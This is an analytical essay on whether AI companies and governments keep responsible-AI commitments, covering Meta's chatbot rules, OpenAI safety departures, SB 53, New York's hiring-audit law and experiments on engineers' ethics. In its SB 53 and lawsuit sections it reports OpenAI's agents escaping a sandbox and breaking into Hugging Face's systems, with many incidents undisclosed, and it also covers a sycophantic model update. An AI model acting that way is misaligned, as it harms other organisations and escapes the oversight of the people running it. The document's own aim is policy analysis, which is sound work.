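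Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passage an error and removed it after Reuters asked about it. An error is conceivable in a 200-page document. A reviewer who read it in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes per page, and each department might have assumed that another was checking the parts about children. But according to Markey's letter, the standards repeatedly used hypothetical conversations with children as examples, so the reviewers would have had to miss the subject more than once.

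Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law scholar who studies how technology companies regulate speech, suggests another explanation with her distinction between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. Meta had years of experience deciding what to tolerate from its users. Its staff may have carried that habit over to the chatbot, when they needed to decide what the company's own product should say. This is only a guess, but it would explain why experienced reviewers approved the examples.

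*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), a US senator's demand for documents, asked for every version of Meta's standards, including marked-up drafts, and a list of the products the standards governed. The drafts would show whether the permissive examples had been there from the start or had replaced stricter ones. A reporter's question prompted Meta to change the rules, and no one with authority inside the company appears to have asked it first.

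### Four people who left OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That averages one report every three and a half months if the work spanned his whole time there. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves on to each new launch too quickly to take proper precautions.

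Robinson blamed the company's culture, not bad faith among his former colleagues. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he describes them as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He called the culture "broken" in a radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale grows as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated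 like nuclear power plants*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

The sycophantic update is evidence both for and against iterative deployment. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, real users exposed it within days, and the company soon restored the old model. Iterative deployment works tolerably well when a company can undo a release that quickly. It is much less suitable for agents that might break into other companies' systems, because restoring an old model doesn't undo a break-in.

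Robinson was well placed to know how much time the schedule left for safety reports, but his job gave him less insight into why executives chose the dates. He is also a single witness, and he left in disagreement.

OpenAI said it had fired the other three, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

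The researchers disputed this. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Jasmine Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three people who help AI whistleblowers, includes her account.

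The dispute also concerns a commitment. According to Koch's chronology, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals, promising among other things that the company would work with an independent outside evaluator.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can send material to an evaluator out of concern for safety and still break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI did not specify what the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule was clear. Evaluators often need sensitive information. If a company has not decided in advance what they may see, the employee who deals with them has to decide and takes the blame if the decision is wrong. Ali and colleagues found that individuals who tried to stop launches carried a similar risk.

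The researchers also said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). That could happen even if OpenAI's version is correct, because most of the researchers' former colleagues can't check the facts either and may decide it is safer to say less.

### Had the departures become normal?

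People who repeatedly depart from a safety standard without an accident may stop seeing what they do as a departure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets had to contain hot gas, and the design made no allowance for damage to them. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and accepted the risk. The damage recurred, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement.

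Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed their procedures, and that a series of reasonable-looking decisions had gradually changed what they considered acceptable. Many people had thought the managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. Schedule pressure did matter, because it had become part of ordinary work. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. They had seen a worrying pattern but had few numbers to support it, and their managers overruled them.

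That meeting resembles OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o, although the possible harms were very different. In both cases, experts sensed a problem they could not quantify, and the people in charge expected them to show that launching was dangerous instead of asking for better evidence that it was safe. But a single bad decision is not enough for Vaughan's concept, which requires a standard, repeated departures from it, and people who have come to accept those departures.

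| Case | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update | Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time without adding a launch test. | No earlier standard had slipped, because OpenAI had never tested for sycophancy before launch. |
| Weak monitoring | Executives put the schedule ahead of a safety concern. | Two employees objected, so the practice was not normal to everyone. |
| Meta's standards | Several departments approved rules that shocked outsiders. | It is unclear whether the rules had once been stricter. |
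| OpenAI's launches, as Robinson describes them | The company expects some failures and has a name for the method that produces them. | OpenAI chose the method openly and says it keeps improving its safeguards. |

Robinson's account comes closest to Vaughan's idea. A company that treats each failure as a lesson for the next release stops seeing failure as a reason to question the method, much as NASA stopped seeing damaged seals as a reason to ground the shuttle.

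The monitoring case fits normalization worst. If executives received a specific warning and replied that the models had to come out on time, they made a trade-off they could recognise, which is close to the explanation Vaughan rejected for NASA. The case would look more like normalization if OpenAI had already run many poorly monitored tests without trouble and executives had found that reassuring. That record should have reassured them very little, because if weak monitoring led to a serious incident in one test out of 50, there would still be a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of getting through 20 tests without one.

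### When the commitment held

Companies do sometimes keep their commitments when they launch a model. Anthropic's framework required stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached this threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. It released the model with the safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Nine months later, OpenAI was similarly uncertain about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy but decided that the corresponding safeguards did not apply.

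Anthropic's example is good but imperfect. About a week before the release, the company narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by some employees with privileged access. Anthropic also didn't have to choose between safety and its launch, because it had the safeguards ready in time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company suspended limited staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It then used the failures to design new tests. Because only OpenAI staff were using the model, the pause did not affect paying customers.

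As far as their accounts show, both companies were able to act without withdrawing a product or missing an announced date. A harder test would involve a finished model, a public launch date and a safeguard that needs another three months.

### What case reports leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies keep their commitments, because failures attract far more attention than compliance. Suppose employees raise a serious concern before each of 100 launches, and the company deals with it properly in 80 of them. If reporters learn about half of the 20 failures but only one in 40 of the successes, the public hears of ten failures and two successes. The company then appears to fail 83% of the time, when the real figure is 20%. The public also never hears of the other ten failures, so the reporting exaggerates the failure rate but understates the number of failures.

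Leaks and company announcements are biased in different ways. Someone who leaks a document usually thinks something in it is wrong. A company has good reason to publicise a safeguard it switched on, as Anthropic did, but little reason to describe an ordinary argument that ended in a sensible delay. Most internal rulebooks stay secret, whether they are good or bad. Willison (2025), a blogger who commented on the Meta leak, understood the secrecy but found it frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to how these systems are likely to behave.

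Case reports are better evidence of how a commitment can fail. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update shows that a company can let favourable user ratings outweigh expert testers' unease, since OpenAI admitted doing so and had little to gain by inventing it. To judge whether the decision was unreasonable, we would also need to know what testers said before the launches that went well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had felt that every one was slightly off, and the others had caused no trouble, their doubts about the April update carried little information. If they had objected only to that one, OpenAI overruled a warning it had good reason to trust.

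## Does turning a principle into law give it force?

Executives can launch a product despite a tester's doubts, but they cannot waive a statute. A legal duty should therefore withstand pressure to launch better than a promise does. There is good evidence that law helps people inside companies get attention and money for responsible AI work. The evidence that it changes products is much weaker, because laws, like principles, still have to be implemented.

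### A lever inside companies

Deng and colleagues report that studies of European practitioners found consistently higher awareness of responsible AI. Practitioners in Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and several other countries often traced their knowledge, especially of privacy and security, to the GDPR. In the United States and Britain, people more often first learned about responsible AI through company policies and public debate.

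Awareness does not require a binding law, however. Australian practitioners credited their government's AI Ethics Principles, which are voluntary.

Law seems to matter more when practitioners ask for resources. In several of the studies, they used the risk of breaking the law to win support, presenting responsible AI work as a condition of operating in a regulated market. The argument worked particularly well in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. Even before a law took effect, the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, create specialised jobs and set money aside. Some practitioners consulted people who were drafting the EU's AI Act so that their toolkits would match it.

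These are mostly practitioners' accounts of what persuaded their managers, and getting a budget doesn't mean the product improved. Even in regulated fields such as finance, companies rarely assigned anyone qualified to run the fairness tests they required.

A law that strengthens one principle can make another harder to follow. Every study of healthcare AI in the review described developers struggling to share data with clinicians because of privacy and compliance rules. Restrictions on collecting demographic data also made it harder for companies to recruit testers from marginalised groups. If the hiring company's lawyers forbid it to store applicants' sex, the ban protects privacy but prevents the company from running the promised fairness test.

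### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 should be a good test of whether law helps, because it turns a vague principle into a few specific tasks. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use an automated hiring tool have had to get an independent bias audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants that they use the tool.

The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The hiring company's tool passed its original trial, but its impact ratio for women would have been 0.45 (13.5% divided by 30%). A customer in New York could publish that figure and keep using the tool, since Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Gaikwad and colleagues write that the city required companies to follow a procedure and left remediation to other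 mechanisms, such as discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these figures do not show that the other employers broke it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for example when its score counts for more than any other criterion. An employer can decide that its recruiters weigh the score equally with interviews and references, publish nothing, and tell nobody how it decided. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance"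 when an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

The same freedom may explain why nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Suppose 60 employers have tools above that level and 40 have tools below it. If 15 employers in the first group and one in the second publish their audits, 94% of the published audits will show a ratio above 0.8, even though only 60% of the tools have one.

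A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city was making little effort to detect violations. The department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also called the city's helpline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, and staff misrouted three-quarters of the calls.

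### Rules for the government's own AI

Governments have also struggled to follow rules they set for themselves. In a 2023 study, Lawrence, Cui and Ho looked for public evidence that US agencies had carried out 45 requirements from two executive orders and a statute on the government's use of AI. The researchers could verify fewer than 40% of them, according to Gaikwad and colleagues.

Agencies may have done some of the work without publishing anything, so the true figure could be higher. But several of the requirements were to publish something. Nearly half of the agencies that Lawrence and colleagues examined had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Few people had much to lose from an inventory, so in Matland's terms this was close to an administrative task, where the outcome depends mainly on resources. Lawrence and colleagues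 likewise blamed the agencies' lack of capacity.

The rules themselves also changed. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories but dropped both requirements, so an official could have spent a year preparing notices that were no longer required.

### What California's SB 53 enforces

California took a different approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, rather than prescribing how to handle those risks. Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said the law codified voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

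The law applies most fully to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations.

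Legislators weakened several provisions of California's SB 53 before passing it. The first column of proposals below comes from *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft and proposed amendments. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes the later changes to audits and revenue.

| Provision | Text or amendment proposed in July 2025 | Final law |
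|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that a company must report | Incidents causing death, injury or damage to property rights | Incidents causing death or injury |
| Outside audits of compliance | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |

Bowen would have recognised this as policy reduction, because the bill became easier to pass by doing less. The resulting gap became apparent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion because it injured nobody, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under the July 2025 wording, Hugging Face's losses might have been enough to require a report. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that it was still strong, but by September he was calling the gap a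 mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Without audits, enforcement depends heavily on insiders, and the law protects only some of them. A panel convened by the governor recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a promised test had not taken place would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The July draft protected reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators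 such as METR.

### Does enforcement encourage weaker promises?

SB 53 sets no standard for how demanding a framework must be, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose a similar law made the hiring company comply with its own fairness policy. The policy requires engineers to test the tool before every major release, but they miss one test in ten. With four major releases a year, the company can expect a violation every two and a half years. If its lawyers change the policy to "We assess fairness where appropriate", the engineers can miss the same tests without an obvious violation.

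The incentive also affects disclosure. The July draft required the report accompanying each new model to cover the risk assessments the developer carried out under its own protocol, so a developer that promised fewer assessments would have had fewer results to publish.

Two disputes between OpenAI and the Midas Project show why a lawyer might prefer vaguer wording. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could say that its framework was ambiguous. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the group accused the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including some on loss of control. An outsider can check whether a promised document exists much more easily than they can settle what a row in a table means.

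Several things might deter companies from weakening their frameworks. The law makes them publish and justify material changes, so critics can compare the old text with the new. The ban on misleading statements limits how far a company can describe weak practices in reassuring language. Published frameworks could also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, as Transformer pointed out. If a model caused serious harm, a victim's lawyer could show the jury what the company had promised, or what its rivals did that it had not.

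These constraints work better on promises a company has already made. People notice when a company deletes a promise, but hardly anyone notices when it never makes one, so a developer writing its first framework can leave out whatever might cause trouble. The liability argument also depends on some companies keeping high standards. If all companies adopt vague frameworks, "reasonable care" may come to mean what those frameworks describe, much as Edelman found with employers' discrimination procedures.

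It is too early to say which effect is stronger. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but it had other reasons, including competition. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how specific covered and exempt developers' frameworks were before and after January 2026, though there are few developers to compare.

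The fines alone probably won't make a company keep its promises. The smallest company in the top category takes in about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. If keeping a promise would delay a launch by a month, paying the fine is cheaper. But a public finding that the company broke the law could cost it far more in lost customers and private lawsuits, so its lawyers may still care about how the promises are worded.

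### California's suit against OpenAI

When California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, it relied on much older and more general laws. The complaint's title page cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but not SB 53.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" despite its public assurances about secure test environments. This gives a published promise legal force in a different way from SB 53. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke its framework, whereas here it can argue that the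 company's statements misled people about what it was doing.

The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, outsiders did not know about most of the incidents until the state opened an investigation. Even then, Bonta says, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

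OpenAI replied to California's lawsuit that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total penalty under the older law would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each person whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

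Four days before the state sued, several non-profit groups prepared a broader complaint under the same competition law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on the companies' own warnings, such as a statement in Anthropic's registration documents that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If courts accept such warnings as evidence that a company knew its products were dangerous, lawyers will have a reason to discourage candour as well as specific promises. But if a company says nothing about a known danger, investors and customers can sue it for concealment.

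### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation, and to meet tougher cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

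Darren Kimura, chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, saw a possible commercial motive. Established developers can afford safety staff and monitoring software more easily than new ones, so strict rules may protect them from competition. OpenAI had used much the same argument against state regulation a year earlier. Kimura added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. While the $500 million threshold remains, the objection applies mainly to companies that have just crossed it. It would become more serious if California extended the duties to smaller developers.

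OpenAI also has a reason to want such rules even if it cares only about safety. By August it had paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, because it judged that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. It said that the stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that adopts such safeguards alone may fall behind. SB 53 does little about this, because it holds each company to its own framework and lets a rival write an easier one. Requiring the same monitoring from every large developer would remove that advantage.

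The proposal would also have applied directly to the tests that led to the intrusion. By itself, it would not have ensured that anyone acted on the monitoring results, since OpenAI's executives had already put the release schedule ahead of a warning.

### Europe's later deadline

The EU's AI Act sets common duties for companies, but it began applying to them at different times. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, a far greater deterrent than California's $1 million per violation.

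Hiring software falls under the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, which require risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules were also due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

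A company gains little from complying before the standards are published, since it may have to redo the work. But the delay weakens the legal argument that practitioners have used to get resources inside companies. Suppose a specialist at the hiring company had got funding for two testers by citing the August 2026 deadline. Her manager could now reasonably move them to another project for a year, and might doubt the next deadline too. In the same month as the European agreement, Colorado replaced its own AI Act, which had been due to take effect that June.

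## What makes a principle hold in daily engineering?

A specialist who can no longer cite a legal deadline needs another way to get engineers and managers to follow a principle. Researchers have proposed many remedies but tested few of them. The table grades the main ones by the strength of their evidence. Experiments count for more than interviews because, without random assignment, a remedy can appear to work when careful companies are simply more likely to adopt it. Measuring a product also counts for more than asking people what they would do.

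| Remedy | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Better training data | A randomised experiment that measured engineers' models | Good, but from a single experiment |
| A reminder about bias | The same experiment | Good for accuracy, poor for bias |
| Showing developers a code of ethics | A randomised experiment on stated intentions | Fair evidence that it does little |
| Enforcing the code | A meta-analysis with few studies of enforcement | Fair |
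| A written description of the data | A randomised experiment with 23 engineers | Weak but encouraging |
| Release gates, shared tests, tools designed with their users, revised procedures | Case studies and practitioners' accounts | Weak but plausible |

### Having a code and enforcing it

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects those decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical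 standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations. In one, they had to decide whether to take data home to finish some work.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that cut pollution only when it detected an official test. Judging from the response counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) would have written such software, as would 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%).

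With groups this small, a gap of less than about 19 percentage points could easily be chance, so the researchers would probably have missed a code that changed one decision in ten. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general statement. A code might achieve more at a company that had never mentioned ethics. Earlier experiments in other professions had mixed results.

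A news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. Nineteen of them mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of those 19 would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. An experimenter could test this by telling the story to a random half of a new group.

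*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled earlier research on unethical decisions at work. Its results support Mittelstadt's point that a code works only where organisations enforce it. Several factors also predicted people's behaviour more strongly than they predicted their stated intentions. An experiment that measures intentions, like the one with the ACM code, could therefore understate an effect on behaviour.

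*Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the finding about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. Companies that enforce their codes may also have better managers, which would reduce misconduct anyway. The paper also reports that conscientious people respond more strongly to enforcement. If so, the threat of a reprimand will least influence the engineers most likely to skip a fairness test, and the hiring company would do better to make the test hard to skip.

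### Data, reminders and technical advice

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) came closer to everyday AI work because it measured what engineers built. About 400 engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from details like those on a job application. The engineers then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. Most were attending a university's machine learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers.

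The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups.

| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Data that left out some kinds of people, as real datasets often do | The comparison group |
| Data that represented the whole population | Less biased predictions |
| The flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they were less erratic |
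| The flawed data, the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting the flaw | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those who got only the reminder |

Better data helped most, and about a third of its benefit came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when their data was representative. The researchers also varied the incentives at random. In their registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe setting students different pass marks and offering different amounts of extra credit. An hour's work improves a model more when the data is good, so engineers have more reason to do it. This suggests that the hiring company should collect more applications from older people before offering bonuses for fairness.

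A reminder can make an engineer's model more accurate without reducing its bias. A model's average squared error is the square of its bias (how far off its predictions are on average) plus its variance (how widely they scatter). Suppose a model underrates women by 10 points on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. Its average squared error is 10² + 20², or 500. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15 points, the average squared error falls to 10² + 15², or 325, but the model still underrates women by 10 points on average.

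The poor result for technical advice fits what practitioners report. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the expertise to do it. In a 2022 study, participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex, but a model can often infer sex from other details. People using a guide seem to need help from someone who has used it before. Several studies recommend mentoring and peer learning groups, though none of the experiments above tested these.

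Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But engineers of the same sex, particularly men, tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging a man's model with a woman's improved the predictions. If two models each have an error variance of 400 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two has an error variance of 300, or 200 if the errors are uncorrelated. A company gets this benefit only if it combines the models, not if it adds a woman to the team and then uses one man's model.

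In the experiment, the engineers earned their grades or prizes for accuracy across the whole population, so reducing bias also improved their results. At a company, a fairer model may reduce sales or delay a launch. The bootcamp participants also averaged only 1.2 years of work experience. The remedies may rank the same at a company, but a reminder would probably have less effect on an engineer whose manager wanted something else.

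### Noticing a problem in time

Engineers have to notice a flaw in the data before they can correct it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. Each had about 25 minutes and thought aloud while working. The sample photographs were mostly of white men. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, which describes what a dataset contains, where it came from and what it is suitable for.

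Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without. If the datasheet had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least seven of the 11 engineers who raised a problem in the datasheet group about 15% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. In Boyd's recordings, one engineer skimmed the datasheet muttering "don't care", then read that nobody had analysed the effect on the people photographed and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Another never opened the datasheet and raised no ethical problem even when asked directly.

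Boyd's datasheet was also unusually candid in stating that the photographs came from a source whose users were heavily white and male. A datasheet that left this out might have reassured engineers instead. One participant took the document's existence as a sign that someone had probably already discussed the concerns. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers may have been unusually alert to racial bias and policing.

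People also look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this during the recruitment of researchers at a large international economic organisation. Candidates did a coding task in which a simple error led, at random, to either an expected or an unexpected result. They were almost 20% more likely to detect the error when the result was unexpected.

Engineers who check a fairness test could easily do the same, although the candidates were not testing AI products. Suppose the engineers expect a tool to pass, and 100 faulty tests wrongly pass it while another 100 wrongly fail it. If the engineers catch 50 of the false passes, they would catch almost 60 of the false failures. About 50 false passes and 40 false failures would remain, so honest checking would bias the results towards launching the tool. The hiring company could counter this by having someone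 review a random sample of the tests that the tool passed.

### Gates and shared tests

The evidence for changing how a company is organised comes mostly from practitioners. From the studies they reviewed, Deng and colleagues conclude that responsible AI work lasts longer when companies build it into steps engineers already go through, such as product reviews, model evaluations and launch gates. Work done outside those steps is easy to postpone when time or money runs short.

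Some researchers have proposed overseeing high-stakes AI decisions with algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve medical research on people. According to Deng and colleagues, such boards remain fairly rare, and many lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. If a board lacks authority, product teams could bargain even good advice down to the "minimum viable ethics" that practitioners have described.

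The gatekeeper, the person who can refuse a release, should not report to whoever is responsible for the launch date. Gatekeepers also need a rule for what happens when they disagree with the product team, and some protection if they refuse an important release. If executives can quietly move a gatekeeper to another job, the gatekeeper may have to rely on whistleblower law, which does not cover everyone.

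A gate at the end of a project also comes too late for many problems. If the hiring company learns in the first week that its data includes few older people, it can collect more data on them while the engineers build the rest of the tool. Three days before launch, the gatekeeper would have to choose between a long delay and an unfair product. An early check makes the gatekeeper less likely to have to refuse a launch, which makes the job more tolerable.

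Shared tests reduce each team's work. The hiring company's engineer needed ten working days to test all 20 occupations. Suppose a central team spends 15 days automating the test, after which each run takes half a day. Including the automation, testing two releases would take 16 days instead of 20, and testing ten would take 20 days instead of 100. The engineer who tested only the five largest occupations would no longer have a reason to leave out the rest.

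When teams share a fairness test, they all inherit its mistakes, just as engineers who rely on the same AI agent may inherit the agent's. Each pass also makes the others look more credible. Someone should check the test itself, for example by running it on a deliberately unfair model to see whether the model fails.

No one has to act on the results of even a good shared test, as one ethics team found after adding a fairness metric to its company's A/B tests. Customers can sometimes create pressure to act. In two recent studies that Deng and colleagues cite, work on explaining models' decisions gained support inside companies once customers asked for it. Customer pressure will help less with fairness to job applicants, because applicants don't buy the hiring tools.

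### Fitting the remedy to the work

Because many practitioners find guidelines too abstract, some researchers have designed new tools with the people who will use them. Deng and colleagues count 19 studies out of 161 that make proposals for a particular application, field or stage of development, and many of these proposals were designed this way.

Zijie Wang and colleagues worked with ten AI practitioners on Farsight, which helps people spot possible harms while they are still prototyping with a language model. Edyta Bogucka and colleagues designed an impact assessment template with developers and compliance specialists. Users liked that the template matched the requirements of the EU's AI Act and fitted into their existing process.

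Praise from users shows that a tool is usable, which is an achievement given how many go unused, but it doesn't show that the finished products harm fewer people. Practitioners might also prefer a tool because it requires less work. Researchers could test whether Farsight reduces harm by giving it to half of a company's teams and comparing the harms found in the two groups' products after launch.

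Teams can also adapt a remedy themselves, as practitioners did when they rewrote fairness checklists in a 2024 study by Michael Madaio and colleagues, cited by Deng and colleagues. The hiring company could let teams reword any item or choose how to answer it, but require someone outside the team to approve deletions so that teams can't drop awkward questions on their own.

*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth et al., 2022) advises companies to update the steps already in their software process instead of adding new ones, because employees tend to see a duplicate procedure as pointless. The drug company AstraZeneca tried to avoid creating a parallel system. It published principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020 and let its business areas develop their own ways of applying them. It supported these efforts with guidance documents, an online playbook,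 an internal consultancy with a board for resolving problems, and an independent audit.

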